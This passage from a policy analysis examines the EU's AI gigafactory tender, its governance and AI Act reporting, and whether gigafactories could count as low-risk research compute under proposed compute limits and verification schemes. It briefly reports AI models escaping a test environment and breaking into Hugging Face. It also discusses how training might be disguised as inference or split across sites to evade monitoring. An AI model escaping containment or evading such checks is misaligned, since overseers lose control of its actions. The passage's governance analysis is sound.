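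However, Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, has set conditions for taking part in the gigafactory tender because he expects too little of the site's capacity to be used on the terms offered, according to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft*. A company considering a bid has an interest in asking for better terms, so his comments are partly a negotiating position. But they are consistent with the numbers, since the public would buy only about a tenth of a site in phase 1 and the operator would have to sell the rest. A full gigafactory costs at least 16 times as much as the Munich expansion, so a waiting list in Munich doesn't prove that the larger site would fill up.

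The tender also suggests that gigafactories will do a lot of inference. Ready-to-use AI gets 40–50% of the public hours at first, and a bidder that does not show a clear path to offering it will lose a significant part of its service score. Even OpenAI used only about half its computing in 2025 for research and training. A gigafactory with hospitals, manufacturers and ministries among its customers would probably use a smaller share for training, unless one developer rented much of the site.

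Inference and adaptation are therefore the most likely main use in phase 1, though the evidence is indirect. The Munich reports do not break down the site's hours between training and inference, and the public share, one-tenth, is too small to determine how the rest is used.

### Would American cloud companies rent most of it?

Open Future, a digital policy think tank, has made the most detailed case for a different outcome. It argues that the customers large enough to make a gigafactory profitable will probably include the American technology companies whose dominance the programme is supposed to reduce. EuroHPC allows these companies to be anchor customers, and a bidder can use their commitments as proof of demand.

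The argument rests partly on how the European data centre market works. In its impact assessment for the Cloud and AI Development Act, a proposed EU law, the Commission found that operators often lease new capacity to Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google because these contracts bring a faster return on investment. This finding is valuable because the Commission is behind the gigafactories and has no obvious reason to exaggerate American dominance.

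It concerns colocation, though, where customers usually rent space and power and install their own machines. A gigafactory operator buys the chips itself and rents out computing capacity. Amazon and Google design their own AI chips and may prefer to use those. Microsoft's arrangement with Nscale in Sines shows that at least one large American company will also rent computing capacity from a specialist in Europe.

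EuroHPC has tried to limit the risk. A bidder that relies on a few large customers at first must present a plan, with dates, for attracting a broader group of European users and explain what it would do if one of the large customers left. But the bidder proposes the plan, which is scored as part of a business model worth five points in total. This is much weaker than giving European users priority, as the German AI association had requested. A consortium with one signed contract from an American cloud company and a vague list of future European customers could still score reasonably well, because the contract is much better evidence of income.

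American companies could rent most of a site without training frontier models there. They have access to much larger sites at home, and would have more reason to use European capacity to serve European customers, many of whom want fast service and local data storage. Much of that work would be inference, so the forecast that American companies will rent the capacity is compatible with the forecast that it will be used mainly for inference.

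Open Future also questions building so much before the demand exists. It argues that the EU is steering European AI towards needing very large computing facilities. This is a fair criticism of the spending, because the same money could have gone to smaller centres, data or researchers' salaries. It is less convincing as a prediction about the models, because thousands of small jobs can share a gigafactory's chips, so developers who prefer small models can use the site too.

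### How far has public computing shifted?

The shift in funding is still modest, because the firm commitments for phase 1 of the gigafactories, up to about €2 billion, are somewhat smaller than the investment in AI Factories. Gigafactories will become by far the larger programme only if the EU and the states also pay for phase 2.

The change in capacity is bigger and comes sooner. At their minimum sizes, the seven sites would together have 220,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1. If the public spent the full €2 billion at €2 per H100-equivalent hour, it would get 1 billion hours over five years. That equals about 23,000 H100-equivalents running continuously, or roughly one extra JUPITER for public users. Commercial customers would get the other 197,000, more than eight times as much.

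Public support is therefore helping to create a lot of commercial computing capacity and much less public capacity. Its purpose has changed accordingly. EuroHPC awards research time mainly for project quality, but it will choose gigafactories largely for their price, size, engineering and ability to find paying customers.

Scientists keep their current computing time, because the tender is for hours at new sites and leaves the existing supercomputers in place. They could be worse off after 2027, when the next EU budget will have to cover both phase 2 of the gigafactories and any new research supercomputers. It may be harder to refuse funding to a gigafactory that is already open, with private investors waiting for the promised expansion, than to a research supercomputer that is still only planned.

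## What would public authorities know about a training run?

The operator of a gigafactory would know who rented its chips, how many and for how long. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, would learn the size of a very large run from the developer if the model was meant for release in the EU. No rule requires both sets of facts to go to the same public body. Authorities will also know much less about the commercial share than about the far smaller public share.

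### The public governance body

Every gigafactory must have a public governance body of representatives from the Commission and the participating states that fund the site. According to EuroHPC JU's June briefing, the Commission and each national contracting authority get one seat each, so a site backed by a single state would have a body of two people.

Under Article 12b(18) of the regulation that the Council of the European Union adopted, the operator needs the body's approval in advance for three things:

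- access agreements with entities from non-EU countries that might raise concerns about the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security;
- substantial changes to the site's legal and financial structure or control, such as a new ultimate owner, a major financial restructuring or the relocation of critical assets outside the EU;
- a significant change in the site's strategic purpose.

Only access agreements normally concern a customer. A body that had to approve an access agreement would presumably see the customer's name and the amount of computing, and could withhold approval until it knew what the customer planned to do. It would not review a contract with a French or Estonian developer. A frontier training run would hardly count as a change of purpose either, since the law defines a gigafactory as a place to develop very large models.

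The tender also tasks the body with regularly monitoring what types of users have access and how well the operator screens them, but it does not define the types. If the operator's list described a developer as "large company, France", the body would learn nothing about the developer's training run.

The other tasks in the June briefing are mostly financial. The body follows the project's financing and can ask about planned changes to the contractor's legal, technical or ownership situation. These tasks may be more informative than monitoring users. A few anchor customers could provide most of a new site's income, so anyone checking whether the site can pay its debts will probably learn who they are and roughly how much they rent.

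The contract with each consortium could go further. Article 12b(17)(b) requires the contract to ensure "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" of the gigafactory by the EU, to protect its strategic interests and security. That wording is not limited to the public share, so EuroHPC could probably use it to make operators report very large training runs. An operator might object that the regulation also protects operators' autonomy in running the site.

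### What the audits cover

By 31 January each year, the company hosting the site must send EuroHPC's Governing Board an audit report and data on the use of the EU's access time in the previous financial year. If a university used that access time for a large run in February 2029, the run might not appear in an audit report until January 2030.

EuroHPC would learn of that run much earlier, because the university could not claim the necessary block of chips itself. EuroHPC would have to request the block, so it would know the dates and the number of chips before the run began. The operator's quarterly payment claims should also show the hours used.

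Each state signs a separate agreement with EuroHPC that covers the state's hours of access, the schedule for using them, and reporting and audit requirements. The regulation does not specify what the reports must contain, so one government might record every project and another only the total number of hours.

Article 12b requires no comparable report on the commercial share. If a developer rented half of a large site for three months, the audit report for that year could be complete and accurate without mentioning the rental. Extending the report to commercial customers would not be simple. The Governing Board includes three private members as well as the Commission and the participating states, and customers might not want the board to see their plans.

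However, technical audits before a site opens and after it expands will give authorities a good count of its chips. According to the June briefing, operators must use their chips only for the gigafactory and may not transfer them without EuroHPC's explicit agreement. The number of chips limits how large any run at the site can be, whoever pays for it.

### What the developer has to report

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, roughly the organisation that develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Renting out chips does not make a company a provider. The tender requires gigafactories to comply with the AI Act, but this does not transfer a customer's duties to the operator. The operator would have a provider's duties only if it developed a model itself.

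Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The total covers all of the model's development, which under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines includes later fine-tuning and the computing used to generate artificial training data. The provider of a model above this threshold can argue that the model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does.

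The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The guidelines expect developers to estimate the total compute before the main run starts. The Tallinn company, for example, rents 10,000 H100-equivalents to train a language model with just over 10²⁵ FLOP. It knows the planned total when it books the chips, so the AI Office should hear of the model before training begins or within the first two weeks.

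The provider must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office, including the number of FLOP, the training time and the energy used. The Act's list of required contents does not include the data centre. The AI Office could therefore receive an accurate notification without learning that the run took place in a gigafactory, unless it asked.

Providers of models with systemic risk have to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into a timetable. A developer that signs the safety chapter:

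- adopts a written safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and gives the AI Office a copy;
- sets points during development, for example at certain amounts of training compute, at which it will run lighter tests on the model;
- gives the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time it releases the model.

Mistral signed the code in 2025 and Meta refused. Developers that have not signed still have the legal duties but must show compliance in some other way. For authorities, the code's main benefit is the safety report, which covers what the model can do, something they can't learn from the FLOP total alone.

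Whether the Act applies depends on where a developer offers its model, not where it trains it. An American or Japanese company could train a model in a European gigafactory, offer it only at home and have no duty to notify the Commission. Gigafactories may also host work that the Act exempts, namely models developed solely for scientific research and systems used exclusively for defence or national security.

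Most adaptation of existing models will also fall outside the notification duty. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model the size of Grok 4, that threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take a large gigafactory in phase 1 about four months using all its chips.

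### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information under Article 91, evaluate models and get access to them under Article 92, order corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101 (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

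The EU amended the AI Act just before these powers took effect. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems but did not change the new powers over model providers, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

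It also made the AI Office solely responsible for overseeing AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. If the Tallinn company trained its model at a gigafactory and then ran its own chatbot on that model, the AI Office would supervise both.

The AI Office has started to use its powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

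The Commission unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). A team of that size can read the notifications it receives, but it would struggle to look for unreported runs.

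An incident in July showed how much the EU relies on developers to come forward. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, Gao reported. The incident was a testing failure, not an unreported training run, but the developer is the first to know about either.

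Articles 91 and 92 apply to model providers and give the AI Office no explicit right to see a gigafactory's billing records, though the Office could ask the developer for its rental contract. The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers. A gigafactory engineer might be able to use it, but may know little about what a customer is training.

### What the operator's records show

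An operator has to keep some records to run its business. It needs the customer's name for the contract and screening, and the number of chips and hours for the bill. It also measures power, since electricity is one of its main costs. The Tallinn company's chips would draw roughly 5–12 megawatts for a month, based on EuroHPC's power estimate for phase 1.

How much more the operator knows depends on what the customer rents:

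| The customer uses | The operator ordinarily knows | The operator may not know |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's development platform | Customer, chips, hours and power, and possibly records of training attempts and model versions | The purpose of the model, and anything the customer encrypts |
| Rented chips with its own software | Customer, chips, hours and power | The software, the data and the model |
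| Chips in an anchor customer's partition | The name it screened, and the partition's total chips and power | How many chips that customer used, when and for what |

The development platform would hold the most information because the tender describes it as including tools that log training experiments and store finished models. A company that trains very large models is likely to bring its own software instead, so the operator will probably know least about the biggest runs.

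This is partly deliberate. EuroHPC JU argues in its tender specifications that companies will bring their most sensitive work to a gigafactory only if they keep exclusive control of their data and proprietary models. Bidders must describe how they will encrypt content across the platform and manage the keys. The protections that stop a foreign government from accessing a company's model may also prevent the operator from seeing it.

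The rule that core data must stay in the EU also covers the site's logs, so a European authority with the legal power to demand them would not have to ask another country for them. But an anchor customer may keep the detailed records of its partition itself, and the rule may not cover those records.

### An upper limit on a run's size

Billing records can set an upper limit on the size of a run, because no run can exceed what the rented chips could compute at top speed over the whole rental. For the Tallinn company's 29-day rental of Vera Rubin chips, that limit is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. A real run would be smaller, and at 40% utilisation it would use about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic or about 5.5 × 10²⁴ in 16-bit. The same bill could therefore come from a run well above the AI Act's threshold or well below it.

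The limit is more useful for ruling runs out. Even at top 8-bit speed, Vera Rubin chips need about 1.15 million H100-equivalent hours to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A customer that rents fewer hours than that at a site cannot have passed the threshold there, unless it trained in 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster still. A large site in phase 1 can supply about 350 million of these hours a year, so at most about 300 customers a year could rent that many, few enough for a small team to check. Many of those customers would be running finished models rather than training new ones.

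One site's records can't establish a model's total computing under the AI Act, which also counts computing that the developer did elsewhere. They also don't show what the customer did with the chips. It could have trained one model or fifty, answered questions from the public or left some of the chips idle. Power use gives a hint, since a large training run tends to draw steady power from many chips at once, while chatbot use varies over the day. But even if an operator could tell that a customer was training one large model, it would not know whether the model was for translating Estonian or designing proteins.

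### Checking what a developer reports

Researchers studying how countries could verify an agreement on AI have worked on much the same problem. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies renting out computing could keep records for regulators and help verify what customers report, because they already collect basic data on chips and hours. This approach would suit a gigafactory well, as long as anchor customers kept the same records for their partitions.

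To learn what a customer trained, an inspector needs evidence about the training itself. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model being trained and that the developer keep a record of the training. An inspector could then repeat small parts of the training to check whether the record matches the snapshots. This would show far more than a bill does, but it requires the developer's cooperation and changes to the chips' software or hardware.

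Baker, Kulp and colleagues described six approaches that could back each other up in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They concluded that governments could eventually use these approaches to check compliance with such agreements without exposing companies' secrets, but that many of the tools did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. Most of them may not be ready in time for a gigafactory that opens in 2028.

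A simpler check would compare the FLOP a developer reports with the upper limit from the operator's records. Because the limit is loose, this would catch only large discrepancies, but it would also reveal big rentals for which the AI Office had received no notification. The Commission is well placed to make the comparison, since it runs the AI Office and has a seat on every site's governance body. However, Article 12b doesn't require the operator to give its billing records to the governance body, or the body to pass anything on to the AI Office.

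## Can a gigafactory count as low-risk research compute?

Neither a whole gigafactory nor the public share of its hours can reasonably count as low-risk research compute, because either could host training runs large enough to require a licence or be banned under the main proposals for limiting AI. A small project can count wherever it runs. The difficult cases lie in between, especially a large open model trained on free public computing time. A government may have good reasons to approve such a run, but exempting it from the limits would be hard to justify.

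### Why anyone would need the label

If governments agreed to limit or monitor frontier training, they would have to decide which computers to leave alone, because nobody can watch all of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes first excluding hardware that could not support a large training run, then checking what the rest is used for. The first step spares people who are very unlikely to add to the risk, such as owners of personal computers, and leaves less hardware to check in the second.

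But a developer wanting to break the rules would look for capacity that nobody checks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between rival powers. Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes training reaches the frozen frontier sooner, and the others have less time to respond. In the same model, cheaper monitoring lets an agreement hold longer, which is a reason for governments to exempt as much capacity from checks as they safely can.

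Gan's point about growth applies to exempt capacity too. Suppose a pause froze training at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, one estimate for the largest models of 2026. A large gigafactory would need about two and a half years to repeat that run in phase 1, but just over a year at full size. Better training methods would shorten that further. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, one year into the pause, a full-size site could train a model that matches the frozen frontier in about four months.

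### Where the proposals draw the line

The strictest compute thresholds come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of very advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require advance approval for runs above 10²². For further training of an existing model, the ban would start at 10²³. Scher and colleagues call these thresholds best guesses and acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

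Other proposals are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. The table shows how long a site would take to reach each limit if all its chips worked on one run, again at 40% utilisation. The small AI Factory is an illustrative site with 2,000 H100s.

| Limit on one training run | Small AI Factory | JUPITER | Large gigafactory, full size |
|---|---|---|---|
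| 10²² FLOP: approval needed (Scher and colleagues) | 3.5 hours | 17 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP: banned (Scher and colleagues) | 14 days | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP: banned (Al Ramiah) or regulated (Miotti, Aguirre) | 5 months | 12 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP: banned (Miotti, Aguirre) | 40 years | 3.3 years | 9.5 months |

Under any of the first three limits, a regulator would have to worry about JUPITER as well as the gigafactories. The difference in size becomes important only at 10²⁷, because a full-size gigafactory, unlike JUPITER, could pass that limit within a year.

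Proposed limits on cluster size lead to a similar conclusion. Scher and colleagues would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be housed in a declared and monitored site. JUPITER is 1,500 times that size, and a large gigafactory at its minimum full size would be 6,250 times. Miotti and Aguirre also propose bans above a certain processing speed, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s for Miotti and 100,000 for Aguirre. If those bans applied to whole sites, JUPITER would exceed Miotti's threshold and the gigafactory would just reach Aguirre's.

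Two groups of researchers leave open how many chips should trigger monitoring. Scher and Thiergart ask whether it should start at 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents. Baker and colleagues limit their checks to work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, and suggest that the threshold could rise to hundreds of thousands. They deliberately exclude smaller uses, partly to limit government intrusion. With a threshold at the top of either range, a gigafactory of minimum size could escape monitoring altogether. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such a high threshold would work, because a state could spread a run over 20 centres with 5,000 H100s each. They think a state could easily afford this even if it cost 30% more than using one site.

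Purpose is harder to measure. The MIRI draft allows and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, if it does not advance general abilities. It restricts research that would greatly improve the training of general-purpose systems, even if a university does the work on a small machine. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on the draft, takes no position on where restricted research should begin. A regulator who classified computing by purpose would therefore have to decide where to draw the line and then find out what each user was doing.

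*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's bill in the US Congress, would limit AI systems by ability instead. It would ban systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit ability, but they note that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. An operator therefore can't use this kind of limit to decide in advance which jobs to accept.

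None of the numerical limits depends on who owns the machine. The MIRI draft names "every supercomputer" as an example of a cluster that needs monitoring, which would include the EuroHPC machines. It allows lighter checks at sites unlikely to be used for AI, so a weather service's supercomputer might get them. It also allows less intrusive checks at sites sensitive for national security, which would help armies and intelligence agencies more than universities.

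Scher and Thiergart suggest instead that governments encourage universities and small start-ups to keep their chips in large data centres, or offer them cheap computing time there through a programme such as NAIRR. Inspectors would then have fewer sites to visit, and researchers could continue their work remotely. A gigafactory could play this role in Europe, but only if it were monitored. The plan would make little sense if a gigafactory were exempt from monitoring because researchers used it.

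### The case for the label

One argument for counting a gigafactory as low-risk research compute is that it has a public governance body, which an ordinary private data centre lacks. The best reply is that the body's powers concern foreign influence, ownership and finance, so it could fulfil its duties without learning of a large training run by a European company. The body would make it easier to add checks on training, but those checks do not exist yet.

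Supporters can also point to EU law, though it applies to every data centre in the EU. EuroHPC JU's tender calls a gigafactory "a trusted environment for innovation governed by European values and law", but being subject to EU law doesn't make a data centre research compute. Microsoft's capacity at Sines, for example, falls under the AI Act too.

The time reserved for research is better evidence, because it guarantees that some scientists will use the site. But the Council of the European Union did not specify how much time to reserve, and the reservation applies only to the EU's hours, which are about 5% of a large site's computing time in phase 1. The reservation supports special treatment for the reserved hours but is little reason to extend it to the rest.

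The strongest argument concerns the free computing time that EuroHPC may give to open frontier models. Training such a model is public-interest work by most definitions. Outside scientists could study it, small firms could build on it, and Europe would depend less on a few American and Chinese developers.

It would still be frontier training, or an attempt at it. According to the regulation's recitals, the next frontier models are expected to bring "a leap forward in capabilities", and a model's abilities do not depend on who paid for the chips. Releasing a model openly can also make mistakes harder to correct, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies if someone later finds a dangerous ability. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using existing open models, so their draft tries to limit further training of them.

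In phase 1, the EU's free platform hours at one large site would allow a training run with about a sixth of the computing used for Grok 4. Supporters of the programme can argue that this is too little for these concerns to matter, and it does make a dangerous surprise less likely. But the run would still be more than eight times the AI Act's threshold, and time donated by member states or the larger phase 2 budget could allow a bigger one.

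A regulator could review such a project instead of banning or ignoring it. The MIRI draft lets a technical body authorise and supervise useful training runs above the draft's ban threshold if it considers the activity safe, as with medical technology. An open European model could go through a similar procedure, in which its public benefit would count in favour of approval once reviewers had examined the plan.

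### The case against the label

The most obvious objection is capacity, since a large gigafactory at full size could reach the AI Act's compute threshold in three days. The best reply is that the frontier keeps advancing, so by 2028 such a site may look quite modest beside the American ones. That is a fair answer to the claim that gigafactories will lead the world, but it doesn't address fixed compute limits. Several proposals set these well below the current record because a given amount of computing produces a more capable model every year.

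Private operation is a reason to require reports from a gigafactory, but it does not show that the site is dangerous. The tender describes a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", as Open Future points out, and an operator that needs revenue has little reason to question a customer's plans. Governments can run dangerous projects too. The MIRI draft lets large data centres remain in private hands as long as inspectors can monitor them. In Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the custodians of AI hardware would report their computing to a national and an international agency, which a private operator could do about as well as a public one.

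Most commercial customers will probably run finished models or adapt existing ones, but even that may not count as low-risk. Under the MIRI draft, the ban on further training starts at about 70,000 H100-equivalent hours, which a customer with 1,000 H100-equivalents would use in three days. Running models may not stay harmless either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules, partly because models gain more from extra computing while they run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence merely by running, but that judgement is probably out of date.

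The last objection, that authorities would know too little about the work, is the easiest to fix, at least in part. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, companies that rent out computing can probably already tell large-scale training from inference using data they routinely hold. A chip's power draw may also help. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second traces from one Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their method separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it.

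This is encouraging, but testing one chip is much simpler than monitoring thousands shared by many customers, some of whom may disguise their work. Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 traces of training that they had altered to look like inference. Even perfect classification would not reveal the size or purpose of a training run. Better data would therefore help a regulator decide which projects to exempt, but would not make the whole site low-risk.

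### The facility, the public share and the project

The table applies the three conditions for low-risk research compute to a whole gigafactory, its public share and a single project.

| Condition | Whole facility | Public share | One project of 50,000 H100-equivalent hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small for a large run | No | No, if a public buyer gets a year's platform hours in one block | Yes, about 7 × 10²² FLOP |
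| Someone reads the plan first | Not for commercial customers | Not guaranteed | Only if the user has to apply |
| Mostly scientists who publish | No | Unclear, since ministries and start-ups also qualify | Depends on the user |

A gigafactory as a whole fails every test for low-risk research compute. Adding more research users would not change the result of the first test, because even a site that served only universities could train a very large model.

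The public share is a number of hours, which buyers can spread out or concentrate. It is a more tempting place for the label because it sounds like a fixed part of the machine. But a year's platform hours at a large phase 1 site would be enough to pass 10²⁵ FLOP if the operator agreed to provide them in one block. EuroHPC could make the EU's half of the hours fit the label reasonably well by attaching conditions, such as requiring an application and limiting each award, but it could not do the same for hours that a government resold to a company.

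A project's risk depends mostly on how much compute it uses. A start-up that uses 50,000 hours can't train anything close to the frontier from scratch, even if it keeps its model secret and never goes before a review panel. A university consortium with 10 million hours might satisfy every scientific condition and still exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. A rule that exempted academic projects and checked commercial ones would therefore exempt the riskier of the two.

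Another problem with an exemption based on the name "EuroHPC" is that the name can come to cover more and larger machines. An existing AI Factory may grow into a gigafactory under an amended hosting agreement. National machines can also receive an official EuroHPC seal if they perform at least as well as one of its established supercomputers. An exemption written for a university's simulations could then cover a much larger site without anyone voting to extend it.

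### Treating the site as frontier infrastructure

The simplest option is to monitor every gigafactory as a possible frontier training site. Inspectors would need to know how many chips it had, how they were connected and whether anyone moved them. The EU's technical audits would provide a good first count. The MIRI draft goes further and requires a chip register updated every 90 days, 14 days' notice of transfers and continuous checks of how the chips are used. Those checks could include cameras, power measurements, on-site inspectors and repeat runs of declared work.

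This need not be a heavy burden for most researchers. The draft requires no approval for runs below 10²² FLOP, or about 7,000 H100-equivalent hours, even at a monitored site. For larger runs, a researcher would have to show inspectors all the training code and data and wait for written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors. Some of the start-ups that now get up to 50,000 GPU hours from an AI Factory in four working days would face these requirements.

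People who study training methods would lose the most. Above 10²² FLOP, the draft permits only techniques on an approved list, which wouldn't yet include a new one. A group could test its idea on a tiny model but might never find out whether it worked on a bigger one. Scher and colleagues intend this, since better methods would undermine their limits on computing. A looser agreement could drop the list and require only reports, as Aguirre's proposal does for computing totals. This would restrict researchers much less, though it would also catch less.

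An international version would also conflict with the tender's rules on keeping core data away from ineligible countries. China is almost certainly one of them, yet the MIRI draft would give Chinese inspectors a veto over a medium-sized training run in Portugal or Finland. The EU could renegotiate its contracts. It could instead insist on European inspectors, but they might not satisfy the other parties.

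This option fails if the threshold is too high. An agreement that covered only sites with hundreds of thousands of chips could exclude every minimum-size gigafactory. A threshold based on the largest sites would also rise as American data centres grew, so a gigafactory could drop out of monitoring even if it kept the same number of chips.

### Setting apart a capped research partition

A second option is to treat most of the site as frontier infrastructure and set a small part of it aside for research, with lighter rules. The cap follows from the limit that the partition must not reach:

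maximum H100-equivalents = FLOP limit ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × seconds)

One H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 40% utilisation. At that rate, the partition could have about 3,200 H100-equivalents if every run must stay below 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days, or about 320 if the limit is 10²⁴.

The first figure is fairly generous. At €2 an hour, the development platform's part of the public share at a large phase 1 site equals about 2,700 equivalents running continuously. A partition of that size would stay just below 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. A single run lasting a year would exceed that limit, so the rules would also have to limit project length.

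Inspectors would have to check that the partition was physically separate, or at least that its users could not borrow chips from the rest of the site. Scher and Thiergart describe a method that might help. An operator could divide chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still run existing language models, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. An inspector could check the cables and cameras without reading anyone's code. But the operator would have to count performance as well as chips, because by the tender's index, 128 Vera Rubin chips equal about 930 H100s and could perform almost 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, almost three times the threshold of the MIRI ban.

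This would give researchers less flexibility. They could no longer combine a year's hours into a short, large run, and those training a big open model would have to apply for approval and work outside the partition. Some chips would also sit idle when research demand was low, because letting commercial customers use them would weaken the separation. The tender covers hours on a shared cloud service, with no guarantee of particular machines, so the public would probably have to pay extra for a fixed partition.

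The cap would also have to fall over time. If better methods continued to cut the necessary computing threefold a year, a partition of 3,200 equivalents would have to shrink to about 1,100 after one year and 360 after two to present the same risk. A government would find it hard to take chips away from universities every year. Seven partitions of 3,200 would together have nearly as much computing as JUPITER, so someone would have to prevent one group from training across several of them.

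### Judging each project by size

The third option is to base the checks on how much computing each project will use, regardless of how the facility is classified. Small projects would go ahead after a basic identity check of the user. Larger ones would need a description of the model, and the largest would need approval before they start. AI Factories already work roughly like this, since an expert panel reviews applications for more than 50,000 GPU hours.

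The review workload looks manageable for the public share. A large phase 1 site would have about 24 million public platform hours a year. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP on Vera Rubin chips takes at least 1.15 million platform hours, so at most about 20 projects a year could do it, few enough for one reviewer to read each plan carefully. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the number would be about 200, which would take a proper team but is still feasible.

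This would burden researchers the least of the three options. A doctoral student who wanted 5,000 hours to study proteins would hardly notice the rule. A large consortium would have to explain its plan and might wait a few more weeks, but scientists already wait about four months for Regular Access. The public benefit of an open model could count at this stage, along with the developer's safety tests and its plan for releasing the model.

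Computing hours are an imperfect measure because users can split a training run across awards. Three partner universities could each apply for a third of the computing, or one company could train for a month in Finland and continue in Germany. Reviewers would therefore have to track each model across awards and count the computing already used to train it. They would also need a separate limit for projects that start from an existing model, because adding 70,000 hours of training to a very capable open model may produce something more dangerous than training a new one for a million hours.

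The biggest gap is the commercial share, because if only public users had to describe their projects, a company with a sensitive plan could rent the chips without disclosing it. A regulator would have to apply the same size limits to paying customers and require operators to ask about large bookings in advance, including those made through an anchor customer. Companies would object to revealing their plans, and some might move to a data centre outside the EU.
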